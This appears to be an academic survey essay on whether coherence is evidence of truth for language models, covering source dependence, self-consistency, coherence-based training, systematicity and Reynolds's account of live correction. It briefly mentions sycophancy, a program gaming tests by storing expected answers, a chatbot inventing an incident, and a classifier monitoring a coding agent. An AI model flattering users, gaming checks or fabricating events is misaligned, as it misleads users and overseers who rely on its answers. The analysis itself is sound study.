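Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that the more coherent of two bodies of text isn't necessarily more likely to be true. In a simple version of their example, Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These reports fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. The larger story is more coherent, but all three statements can't be more likely to be true together than the first two.

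Bovens and Olsson replied that Rick's report is new evidence, and that counting it can make the larger set more probable than the original set was without it. This reply works only if Rick is a real source. If a language model writes the first two statements and then adds the one about the penguin because the passage reads better with an explanation, no new source has reported anything. The longer passage is then no more likely to be wholly true than the shorter one, and usually less likely.

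Bovens and Hartmann (2003) proved a more general result that applies to any formula for measuring the coherence of a set of statements. They found two sets of three statements such that the first is more probable than the second when the sources are less reliable, and less probable when the sources are more reliable. Whichever set the formula ranks as more coherent is therefore less likely to be true at some level of reliability. Olsson (2005) reached a similar result with only two witnesses who report the same thing, by varying the prior probability of their story and how likely they were to be reliable.

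The 99.7% is compatible with these theorems because it came from stated assumptions about reliability and error. The theorems show that no measure based only on the statements' content can always rank the truer set higher. Such measures may still be useful most of the time. In Angere's simulations, almost all established measures gave the more probable set the higher score in most cases. Incoherence also remains a good warning sign, as it was when three chatbots gave three different titles for one dissertation.

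### A thousand web pages can be one witness

Agreement among the documents in a training corpus is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Web pages copy encyclopedias, encyclopedias copy newspapers, and newspapers copy press releases. Suppose a reference book is right about birthdays half the time, and a thousand pages repeat the date it gives for one woman. The probability that the date is right is still 50%. Two pages that agreed would be far better evidence if their writers had each asked her family, even if each writer was right only half the time.

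Next-token training gives the thousand copies much more weight, because its weighting depends on how often a date appears and not on how each page's writer found it out. So a well-trained model would give the copied date a probability close to 1, although the evidence justifies only one half. Deleting duplicate pages would remove word-for-word copies but not paraphrases.

A model could in principle learn to give more weight to sources that agree for good reasons. But the experiment with invented newspapers showed only that models learn patterns of agreement. Its data contained nothing that could have taught them to distinguish sources that confirmed a claim independently from sources that copied it.

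Texts can also share an error without copying. People make the same mistakes in mental arithmetic, remember the same misquotation and fall for the same illusion. The last row of the table shows this case, where the sources never communicate and their agreement still drops to 80%.

### Asking one model many times

Asking a model the same question ten times seems to be an easy way to get ten independent pieces of evidence. Self-consistency samples several solutions to a problem, with some randomness, and keeps the most common final answer. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used in a 2024 *Nature* paper to detect hallucinations, measures how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning. A high value suggests that the model is making the answer up. Suppose six of ten samples say "3 July", two say "July 3rd" and two say "15 June". The entropy is 1.37 bits if each wording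 counts as a separate answer. Grouping the samples by meaning leaves two answers, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and reduces the entropy to 0.72 bits.

Even when a model draws such samples independently, their agreement is stronger evidence of truth if the model's errors are scattered than if they are stable. Imagine two models that are both right about birthdays half the time. The first gives each person's true birthday a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates. When two of its samples for the same person agree, they are right 99.7% of the time. The second has learned half the birthdays perfectly and gives a fixed wrong date for each remaining person. Its samples for the same person always agree, but they are right only 50% of the time.

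In the earlier decoding examples, two samples that agreed would be right 56% of the time when the errors were scattered and 32% when one error was popular. Sampling once at a temperature of 0.5 gives the same figures, because keeping only matching pairs and lowering the temperature to 0.5 both square each probability and rescale. With enough samples, the most common answer is the one the model gives the highest probability. Voting can still be better than greedy decoding in long solutions, because it adds up the probability of all the routes to the same answer.

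In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) asked when a model that becomes more certain also becomes more correct, and proved that it does not always do so. In an invented example, a model might begin with a probability of 0.4 for the true answer and 0.3 for each of two false ones, then write a line of reasoning that leaves the true answer with 0.1 and one false answer with 0.9. Its entropy falls from 1.57 to 0.47 bits even though the true answer has become less likely.

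They tested this on sixteen open models and four sets of problems with known answers. From several points in a written solution, they had the model finish it many times and measured how much its answers disagreed and how often it reached the right one. They calculated the correlation between the entropy of the answers and the surprisal of the right answer, which is minus the log of its probability. A positive correlation means that the right answer usually became more probable as the model's answers disagreed less. The table gives averages for GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

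| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, base | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.36 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.04 |

On GSM8K, the correlation was negative or close to zero for five of the seven base models, and post-training made it clearly positive. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues conclude that next-token training alone doesn't link a model's certainty to the truth, while training on correct worked solutions does. The evidence about next-token training is mixed. Both Qwen base models had strong positive correlations on GSM8K, perhaps because their training text already contained many correct solutions. On an easier set of arithmetic problems, all seven base models had positive average correlations, though three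 were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Post-training doesn't guarantee the link either. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH, where it presumably often grew sure of a wrong answer.

### Training a model on its own coherent answers

Some researchers go further and use coherence as the training signal. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a set of unlabelled claims, such as answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, and have a base model decide which to label true and which false. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest score on

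U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label, given all the other claims and their labels. Contradictions are simple, such as two different answers to the same question both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score goes up. Otherwise it usually rejects the change, and does so more often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. They used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others. The table gives percent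 accuracy on new examples.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Judging maths solutions | Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the benchmark's correct labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Training on crowdsourced human labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Training on the model's own coherent labels | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| Training on GPT-4o's majority vote over ten samples | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
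| An older probe that uses logical consistency only | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 |

Without being told which claims were true, the model came within about a point of its score with the correct labels. Wen and colleagues say they found this suspiciously good, so they reran the experiment from a file with the labels removed, and one of them replicated it with separate code on another model. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search can revise earlier choices. Llama's training data, which the researchers can't inspect, may still have included the benchmark answers, but they point out that the method also worked on internal Anthropic data that couldn't have been in the training corpus.

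One of the paper's illustrations shows why the method avoids the isolation objection here. The example has two pairs of opposing claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other about whether cheating on a programming test or writing correct code is more harmless. Logic requires only that each pair contain one true claim, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them are sensible in one pair but not the other, and these score badly because the labels don't predict each other. The other two are the fully sensible labelling and its mirror image, which are equally free of contradiction. The sensible one scores higher because the base model already associates "harmless" with honesty and correct code. Lewis would have recognised this association, which comes from the training text, as initial credibility.

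The method fails when the model has no such starting point. The researchers built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference, and its accuracy was no better than chance. A harder problem arises when the model has a starting point for the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind on examples that differed in some highly noticeable way besides truth, and all the methods became less accurate. In one test, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. All but one of the methods produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity at least about as closely as their sexual explicitness. A search for coherent labels may therefore find a coherent way to sort the examples that isn't the one the researcher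 wanted.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability, with each answer conditional on the ones before it. Suppose a model is asked whether Ann is older than Ben, and then whether Ben is older than Ann. It gives either answer to the first question a probability of 0.5, and the matching answer to the second a probability of 0.95. The set "yes, no" has a coherence of log₂ (0.5 × 0.95), or −1.07 bits, and the contradictory "yes, yes" has −5.32. But "no, yes" also has −1.07, so coherence doesn't indicate who is older. If the model instead gives a probability of 0.6 to Ann being older, the two consistent sets have −0.81 and −1.40, and choosing the more coherent one turns a slight preference into a definite answer.

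Debate between models is an exact case of maximising this quantity, and Internal Coherence Maximization and repeated training on a model's own answers are closely related. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when some correct labels are available, favouring coherent answers helps most if the model's starting probabilities closely match the distribution the answers come from. They argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice. For training without labels, they offer only a conjecture.

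The theorem defines accuracy as agreement with answers drawn from that same distribution. In a set of correct maths solutions, agreeing with the source means being right. On a question that most people get wrong, the pretrained model approximates what people write rather than the correct answers. Coherence training would then strengthen the misconception, just as it strengthened the lean towards Ann.

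### Whether truths form a system

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that "all the true things are connected in the world" while lies are disconnected from the rest. If so, a model could use the connections to work out what its training data leave out or get wrong. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) examines this idea. It calls truth in a domain systematic if the true statements are consistent and support one another, so that we can infer some from others.

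He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A grid of three rows and three columns contains a single x, which is known not to be in the first row, the third row, or the third square of the second row. Even if nobody says so, the x can't be in the third column, because each of that column's squares is already ruled out. Connected truths contain this kind of redundancy, so a reader can infer a missing one from the others.

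The connections can also expose errors. Queloz describes a detective whose witnesses have conspired to tell a consistent false story. The story will probably eventually clash with something the detective has established beyond doubt, which gives a reason to distrust everything else those witnesses said. Without an established fact to check against, a single falsehood can instead lead to others. For example, the statement "either Paris is the capital of France or 13 is not a prime" is true because Paris is the capital. Someone who accepts this statement and then comes to believe that Paris is not the capital has to conclude that 13 is not a prime.

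Arithmetic is close to the ideal case for treating coherence as evidence of truth, because almost any wrong product conflicts with other calculations. For example, GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 is 9677 conflicts with the fact that ten times 745 is 7450 and three times 745 is 2235, which add up to 9685. But a model benefits from these connections only if its training text contains them and it learns to use them. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 10 for 2 × (3 + 4), while adding first gives 14, so a corpus with both methods contradicts itself. A corpus that always applies the false rule avoids this contradiction, and Krestnikov found that training didn't filter out such consistent false rules.

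Birthdays are at the other end, because if somebody changes 3 July to 4 July in a woman's biography, hardly any other statement has to change with it. The few links that exist tend to be weak. Knowing that Adam Kalai was born in autumn rules out all three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for his birthday, but it leaves about ninety others and provides only 2 of the 8.5 bits needed to identify the date. Two sources that give different dates can't both be right, so incoherence still reveals an error, but coherence with everything else a model has learned won't reveal the date. Much of what people ask about falls in between. For example, a historian can place an undated letter between two events that it mentions, but usually can't work out the exact day.

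Queloz doubts that current training makes much use of such links even where they exist. Next-token training may teach a model to check whether a sentence fits what came before, because that helps it predict the text. Demonstrations and human ratings add some pressure toward consistency, since people choose consistent examples and mark down contradictions. But an answer can be coherent without the model having used the coherence of the facts to reach it, as when a model writes a consistent paragraph about a wrong date.

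He is mainly concerned with values, where he thinks the truths themselves may conflict. He relies on value pluralism, the view of Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams among others. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, some of which conflict, and no common scale for weighing them. For example, being truthful may mean telling a friend something that it would be kinder to keep quiet. If two statements about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken, but the claims of two conflicting values may both hold, and a person who acts on one can reasonably regret the loss of the other. A model that treated every such conflict as an error and removed it would misrepresent what people value. It also couldn't infer a missing truth about values as it can infer a missing product.

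The argument depends on pluralism, and utilitarians deny that values conflict in this way because they measure everything by one value. Even if pluralism is true, judgments about similar cases can still be largely consistent. Someone who thinks it wrong to lie to one patient needs a reason to think it right to lie to another in the same position, and a model could use that consistency. Birthdays give a model little help in filling gaps because the truths about them, though consistent, are barely connected. Values are closely connected, but they also give little help because, if the pluralists are right, they aren't fully consistent.

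### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether a language model is open to criticism for contradicting itself, as a person is, depends on how it was trained. They call something irrational if it falls short of a standard that applies to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if no such standard applies to it, as with a toaster.

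Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas someone who imagines being a chef in a French restaurant has made no mistake. In a model trained only on next-token prediction, they argue, the internal states serve to help match the probabilities in the training text and are defective only if they do that badly. They grant, for the sake of argument, that these states represent the world, and even that the model may build an accurate picture of the world because that helps it predict text. But they reply that if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, it would not be defective for being false.

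People should have consistent beliefs because they are trying to describe one world, and the world contains no contradictions. This reason doesn't apply to a base model, which is trained to predict internet text rather than to describe the world truthfully, and that text contains many contradictions. A model that gave high probabilities to both sides of a contradiction might be reproducing its data correctly, and requiring it to be consistent would go against the only task it was trained to do.

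On their view, if people later train a model by rewarding truthful answers, truth becomes part of the function of its states, and norms of coherence begin to apply to them. Connecting the model to the world, for example through a camera, could have the same effect. So could next-token training on text that developers selected because it was true, but not on text that merely happened to be true.

This last distinction shows that the argument settles little about a model's output. Two developers could train identical models on identical text, one choosing the text because it was true and the other because it was cheap. According to Hofweber and colleagues, only the first model might have beliefs, yet both would give the same answers with the same probabilities. They also acknowledge that human feedback rewards what the raters think is true. Their argument supports the claim that next-token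 training doesn't aim at truth, but it doesn't establish how often a base model gets things right.

Experiments on consistency are hard to interpret because a fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may be failing to meet the standard that fine-tuning introduced, or accurately reproducing contradictory text from its earlier training. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose training models from scratch on text whose degree of contradiction they control. In a companion study led by Peter Hase, the model's probabilities largely tracked the amount of contradiction in the data. But when the researchers tried to change one of the model's beliefs, its other probabilities did not adjust nearly as well as probability theory requires.

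Hofweber and colleagues also define how strongly a model believes a statement. When the model is asked whether the statement is true, its strength of belief is the probability it gives to all the ways of saying yes, divided by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3, "no" has 0.1, and the rest goes to evasive answers, the strength of belief is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the model also believes the statement's negation with a strength of 0.6, the two strengths add up to 1.35, when they should add up to 1.

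Incoherence is arguably a real fault in a model that aims at truth. One way to score the model is to add up the squared distances between its strengths of belief and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. If the model gives a statement a strength of 0.75 and its negation 0.6, it scores 0.42 if the statement is true and 0.72 if it is false. Strengths of 0.575 and 0.425, which add up to 1, score 0.36 and 0.66. The coherent pair does better in both cases, and James Joyce proved in 1998 that some coherent alternative always does. His proof doesn't identify which coherent alternative is close to the truth. A model that gives a popular misconception a strength of 0.99 and its negation 0.01 is coherent but scores 1.96.

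## Telling facts inherited from text from a live check on the world

A set of beliefs can go out of date and stay coherent. Suppose a city raised its single bus fare from £2.00 to £2.40 last Monday, and someone asks a language model trained a year ago what a ticket costs. The model answers £2.00, which was true when people wrote the pages it learned from. That answer fits everything else the model has learned about the city's buses, so a consistency check would not change it.

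Reynolds addresses cases like this in his August 2026 preprint. The model learned the old fare because the operator published it, passengers paid it and people presumably corrected pages that gave it wrongly. This is inherited constraint, whereas the new fare can affect the answer only through a live check, such as a web search or a passenger who corrects the model. Reynolds therefore assesses the whole system that produces an answer, including the model, its prompt and any records, tools, sensors or reviewers connected to it for the task. He leaves out anything that can't affect the answer, because otherwise every chatbot would get credit for all of human science.

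### Why propaganda leaves traces without correction

A model trained on a text inherits constraints from the facts the text describes only if people corrected the text against those facts and the effects of their corrections survived both the selection of training data and the training.

In a hypothetical country, the harvest is good or bad with equal probability each year. A statistics office weighs the grain and reports the result correctly 90% of the time, whether the harvest was good or bad. A party newspaper announces a good harvest every year. Before any report, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the harvest. The office's report removes 0.53 bits of it on average, which is 1 − H₂(0.9), where H₂ is the function used in the calculation about clustered truths. The newspaper's report removes none, however many times it is reprinted, because the paper would have printed the same words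 after a bad harvest.

A model can learn from both sources, and it may learn the newspaper's claim more easily because the wording never varies. The newspaper's editors may also correct their text carefully, but against the party line and their readers' reactions. Reynolds points out that a model trained on such text inherits the effects of those pressures. After a good harvest, the model's answer would be right, but the harvest would not have influenced it.

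Corrections made by checking a text against the facts may also fail to reach the model. European officials corrected the directives that Gracia studied, but the dataset he examined mostly kept the uncorrected passages.

Reynolds expects inherited constraint to be strongest where text records a situation fully and repeatedly, as the move lists did for Othello-GPT. He also expects general patterns to survive training better than the exact details readers need to check a claim, such as quotations, identifiers and author lists. This fits the biomedical test, in which 26 models got journals right far more often than author lists.

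### What it takes to correct an outdated fare

A system that copies a fare of £2.40 from the operator's website has a live check on the fare, but it would also copy a misprint. Reynolds uses the term "corrective control" for the more demanding ability to detect a new error and repair it, and he gives five conditions for it. Suppose the system drafts the answer "£2.00" and then searches the web before replying.

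- Access: the new fare has to reach the system. Having a search tool isn't enough, because the search might return a copy of the page saved last month.
- Detection: the system has to register that the page and the draft disagree. If it searches only for a link to add to a finished answer, it may state the old fare and cite a page that gives the new one.
- Independence: the check must not simply repeat the error. A second model trained on the same old pages would probably confirm £2.00.
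- Attribution: the discrepancy has to be specific enough to guide a repair. A warning that the answer "contains an error" might lead the system to change the name of the bus company.
- Uptake: the system has to be able to change the answer for the better, and in time. An error report that an engineer reads next month is no use to today's passenger.

All five conditions must hold along one connected path. A current feed from the bus company can't correct the fare if it updates a map but never reaches the component that writes answers. Above a minimum, each condition is a matter of degree. Reynolds declines to combine them into a score, and ranks one system above another only if it does at least as well on every condition and better on some.

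He illustrates a failure of uptake with a thermometer connected to a monitor that checks it against a separate standard. The monitor correctly reports that the thermometer has drifted, but the staff ignore every alert. Because the staff are part of the system, the system cannot correct itself, however good the monitor is.

The number of corrections a system makes is a poor measure of this ability, because an accurate system rarely needs to correct anything. Reynolds would measure the fraction of errors a system corrects and the fraction of correct answers it changes.

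Corrections can also be short-lived. If a passenger tells a chatbot that the fare has gone up from £2.00 to £2.40, the chatbot may give the new fare for the rest of the conversation. The next passenger starts a new conversation and gets £2.00, unless the system has saved the correction and loads it.

### How much an independent checker helps

Independence is the only condition that compares one component's errors with another's. According to Reynolds, it depends on how often the checker repeats the model's errors. A shared origin makes repeated errors more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

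Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 200 wrong. Two checkers answer the same questions, and each also gets 200 wrong. One checker is closely related to the model and repeats 150 of its errors, while the other is unrelated and repeats 40, the number expected by chance. The table shows the results under different rules for handling disagreements, assuming that lookups always give the right answer.

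| When the model and checker disagree, the system | Related checker | Unrelated checker |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the checker's answer | 800 right, 200 wrong | 800 right, 200 wrong |
| Declines to answer | 750 right, 150 wrong | 640 right, 40 wrong |
| Looks the answer up | 850 right, 150 wrong | 960 right, 40 wrong |

The unrelated checker wrongly disputes 160 correct answers, compared with 50 for the related one, because both make 200 errors and the unrelated one makes fewer of them where the model is also wrong. These false alarms do little harm if the system then consults a good source. If it adopts the checker's answer instead, it loses as many right answers as it gains.

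Reynolds proposes an experiment comparing two equally accurate checkers that receive the same information and follow the same rule for revising answers. He predicts that the one that repeats fewer of the model's errors will be more useful. The arithmetic above implies that the result would depend heavily on the revision rule.

He also describes a checker already in use, a classifier that reviews the actions proposed by Anthropic's coding agent. It blocks actions it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the working environment, but it doesn't check whether statements are true. Its developers reportedly gave it more information about the code it was protecting, but nobody measured whether that made its errors more independent of the agent's.

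A system's accuracy on bus fares last year doesn't show whether its answers will reflect Monday's change. Reliabilists, who judge a belief by how reliably the process behind it produces true beliefs, might still object that accuracy is enough. They can account for the fare change by describing the process more narrowly, for instance as answering from the operator's current page. Reynolds accepts that this leads to the same verdict. He claims only that looking at what a system is connected to lets us choose the description in a principled way before seeing the results.

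### Whether the fault is indifference to truth

Other critics argue that a language model produces whatever text makes a convincing reply, and that truth plays no part in the process. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to oppose it, from bullshitters, who pay no attention to it. Several writers have applied his account to chatbots. In 2022 Ethan Mollick called ChatGPT "a consummate bullshitter", and said he meant it in a technical sense.

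Fisher (2024) examines this charge and finds it broadly right about the default behaviour of language models. But she notes that Frankfurt's account concerns speakers with attitudes and intentions, which a model may not have. Defenders of the charge reply by distinguishing "hard" bullshit, which involves intending to mislead people about what one is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. On this view, a machine with no attitudes automatically lacks that concern. Fisher objects that the wind in the trees also lacks concern for truth, but it can't be bullshitting when it makes a sound like "shhh", because it isn't saying anything.

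She therefore defines a "mindless" version that doesn't depend on attitudes. A system is mindlessly bullshitting when it answers a factual question with a statement it hasn't assessed for truth. Ordinary next-token generation meets this definition, but a system that checks its drafts or retrieves its answers does not.

In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT described a countryside visit in the summer of 1992, laughing onlookers and Major's good-natured smile. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. Fisher acknowledges that other users could still get false stories from similar prompts, so the second answer may not mean that the system had started checking facts.

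Fisher's standard is also easy to meet, because it requires neither good sources nor true answers. In the bus example, a system that checks its draft against a page saved last month has tried to verify the fare, so it no longer counts as bullshitting, but it still gives the passenger the wrong price. Fisher even imagines a system that assesses its statements and releases only the false ones, which she compares to lying rather than bullshitting.

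It is also unclear what counts as assessing a statement. If the internal truth signals that Ravfogel and colleagues studied count, even a base model assesses some of what it writes. But those signals track what most of the training text says, so a statement that the fare is £2.00 would still register as true.

Reynolds thinks the problem is that the system lacks a connection to the facts, not that it is indifferent to them. This diagnosis is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust an answer, because it identifies what a developer would need to add. The charge of indifference does, however, explain why a system without that connection still sounds as if it had one.

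### Meaning that a model inherits from its sources

A model may also inherit the meaning of its words from human writing, which is separate from inheriting their accuracy. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea of inherited meaning and then raise a problem for it. They start from a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models are cultural technologies like printing presses, passing on what people have written without beliefs or intentions of their own. When a photocopier reproduces a page about Shakespeare, the copied name refers to him because an author used it that way, even if the page was copied by accident.

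Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such sentences inherit meaning in two ways. The individual words come from meaningful human text, and the way the model combines them depends on its training text having been intelligible. A program that picks single words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the sentence as a whole would mean no more than the same letters formed in sand by the wind. A program that takes that sentence from a person and changes the name can produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful.

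Their rough test of this kind of dependence is whether the output would have a property if the training text had it, and lack it if the training text lacked it. Modern models seem to pass this test for intelligibility, since a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. But intelligible text can still be false, as in "Shakespeare was born in 2023."

When applied to truth, their test gives different results for different facts. A model trained on correct text about capital cities usually gets them right, and one trained on text that was consistently wrong about them would presumably get them wrong. But a model often gets a birthday wrong if it appears only once in the corpus, even when the corpus has no errors. Models therefore inherit meaning much more dependably than accuracy. Reynolds wouldn't be satisfied even if a model passed the test for truth, because a corpus could be right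 by luck, like the party newspaper after a good harvest.

Names that a model invents are a problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no human author had used it for him, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training text.

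Perhaps the reference comes from other people involved, such as the raters who gave feedback, the model's creators, whoever wrote the prompt, or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising candidate. But a theory based on readers would count too many things as reference. Suppose a species of frog croaked only before rain, and the croak happened to sound like "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using the English word.

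They suggest another solution for those who accept interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, a model may have beliefs without being conscious or intelligent, and so may be able to introduce a name much as a person does. Not all philosophers accept interpretationism. But having beliefs wouldn't help the model get the bus fare right, because a person who hasn't heard about the increase also gets it wrong.

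The philosopher Quentin Ruyant treats a chatbot's output as a prop in a game of make-believe. Reynolds replies that a sentence can be right within the game and false about the world. Once a newspaper prints the sentence as news, editors and readers can check it and demand a correction, so it is then part of a system with more live checks.

### Routes for facts during training and use

Developers can give a model other ways to take in facts besides next-token training. Some of these work only during training, so they strengthen the factual constraints the model inherits but don't give it a live check on the world.

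| Route | Facts it can let in | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | What raters approve of, and facts they have checked | During training |
| Training against verifiers | Whatever the tests or proof checker cover | During training |
| Retrieval | What the available records say | At use |
| Code execution | Results of calculations, and how a program behaves | At use |
| Image input | What a picture shows | At use |

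In preference training, facts reach the model through the people who rate its answers. Suppose the raters never look anything up, and they approve a fluent false answer 60% of the time and "I don't know" 30% of the time. Training then favours the false answer, much as it does under grading that rewards guessing. If the raters instead check every claim and never approve a false one, training favours "I don't know" over the false answer.

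Reynolds points out that what raters like is also a fact, and that a model can learn it very accurately. He explains sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the model closely following people's approval when the user wanted it to follow something else.

A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a fixed standard, such as tests for code or the rules of proof in mathematics. Its result doesn't depend on whether anybody likes the answer, so it can be a better source of correction than approval. While training runs, the process can meet all five of Reynolds's conditions, but it can also fail some of them. If the tests cover only three inputs, for example, a program can pass by storing the three expected answers. The correction stops when training does. This matters less for arithmetic itself, because sums don't change, but a model that learned arithmetic from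 a verifier can add up bus fares correctly and still use last year's prices.

In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the text the model reads before answering. Reynolds lists three ways this can fail, all of which could affect the answer about the bus fare. The search may use an old copy of the operator's page. It may return only part of a passage, so that the model reads "the fare is £2.00" without "until Sunday". Or it may return a page that resembles the question but is about another city. In each case, which Reynolds calls "decorative" retrieval, the system appears to have consulted a source, but the model never received the new fare.

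The system also has to use what it finds. If finding the right page, extracting the whole passage and following it each succeed 90% of the time, independently, the system gives the new fare in only 73% of cases.

The smallest model in Gracia's study of corrected laws sometimes ignored a passage that the prompt labelled as the correction. A retrieved page containing errors could presumably also mislead a model, much as false sentences in the prompt misled Llama-3-8B. A search of the legal dataset in Gracia's study would usually return the uncorrected text with an official source attached, which might make the error more convincing.

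A checker outside the model, like Ackermann and Emanuilov's Licensing Oracle, still needs a current database. If its database listed the old fare of £2.00, the oracle would approve that fare and block the new one.

Code execution lets a system calculate an answer or test what a program does. Fisher describes a plug-in that let ChatGPT send questions to Wolfram|Alpha, which could, for instance, calculate the distance between two cities from their coordinates. She notes that the exchange sometimes failed, partly because the two systems didn't always connect properly. Even when the calculation is correct, the answer can be wrong if the data are wrong. If a ticket costs £2.40 but the system uses a price of £2.00, its total for ten tickets will be £4.00 too low.

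Running code is most useful for correcting errors when the model revises its work in response to the result. For example, a model can write a function, run it, read the error message and fix the code. But code can pass the available tests without doing what the user wanted, and the system may also call the wrong tool or misread its result.

Image input can give a system facts that nobody has written down. For example, a photograph of today's price list at the bus stop would show it the new fare. Pictures used only in training provide only inherited constraint, which depends on what people chose to photograph and how they captioned it. Reynolds notes that models can still describe objects that aren't in the picture, and he expects images to help more with recognising things than with measuring them. A photograph may show that an object is a parcel but not how much it weighs.

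### Testing whether each route helps selectively

If these routes differ, each should help mainly with the questions that need it. Reynolds has not tested this, but he proposes an experiment in medicine. Some questions would be answerable from guidelines or other records, and others would need a current measurement of a particular patient. Researchers would add retrieval and a measurement tool separately. The invented scores below show the predicted pattern.

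| System | Questions about guidelines, % right | Questions about the patient, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 | 50 |
| Model with retrieval | 80 | 55 |
| Model with a measurement tool | 52 | 78 |

Retrieval improves the guideline score by 30 points and the patient score by 5, and the prediction is about the 25-point difference between those gains. If retrieval improved both scores by 30 points, it would still be useful, but the result would count against the idea that records and measurements are separate routes.

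Most comparisons with and without search use only one kind of question, so they can't show whether search helps with some kinds more than others. The drop in contradicted citations in *MagTrace* is good evidence that access to records helps with a task that depends on them, but it doesn't show whether search would help less with a measurement.

Gracia's experiment on corrected laws is closer to a test of selectivity, because the models chose between the same kinds of passages each time and only the added information changed. Naming the law made no difference. The only additions that helped were the dates and labels, which distinguished the old wording from the new. But all the added information was text in the prompt, so the experiment compared kinds of information, not the ways it reached the models.

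A simpler theory could explain both these results and the predicted medical ones: a system does better when it receives information relevant to the question. Reynolds accepts this, so he sets his account a harder test. It must predict the performance of new combinations of tools and tasks more accurately than a model based only on what information the system receives. Both sides would have to make their predictions before seeing the results. Otherwise, whenever a tool helped, a defender of the simpler theory could say that the tool had supplied more relevant information, and no result could count against the theory.

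The same rule addresses the objection that his categories depend on the researcher's interests. Researchers have to choose which facts and tasks to study, but if they choose before testing, the results can still prove the predictions wrong.

Reynolds suggests testing live checks more directly by giving one system a frozen copy of a source and another access to the source itself. In the bus example, both would answer £2.00 before the price change, but only the system with live access could answer £2.40 afterwards. The two systems should perform equally well if the fare never changed, so the experiment would need a fare change to show the advantage of live access. The simpler theory could also predict this result if it allowed for information that changes over time.

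He also used simulated data to check whether his proposed analysis could recognise success and failure. In one simulation, the simpler account was enough. In another, the routes determined the results, but the measurements were too noisy for his categories to be useful. In a third, his categories predicted more accurately which errors a system would repair, but they didn't help choose what to add to it. In that case, a developer with an outdated bus chatbot still wouldn't know whether to pay for a better search index, a more independent checker or a rule that makes the model use what it finds.
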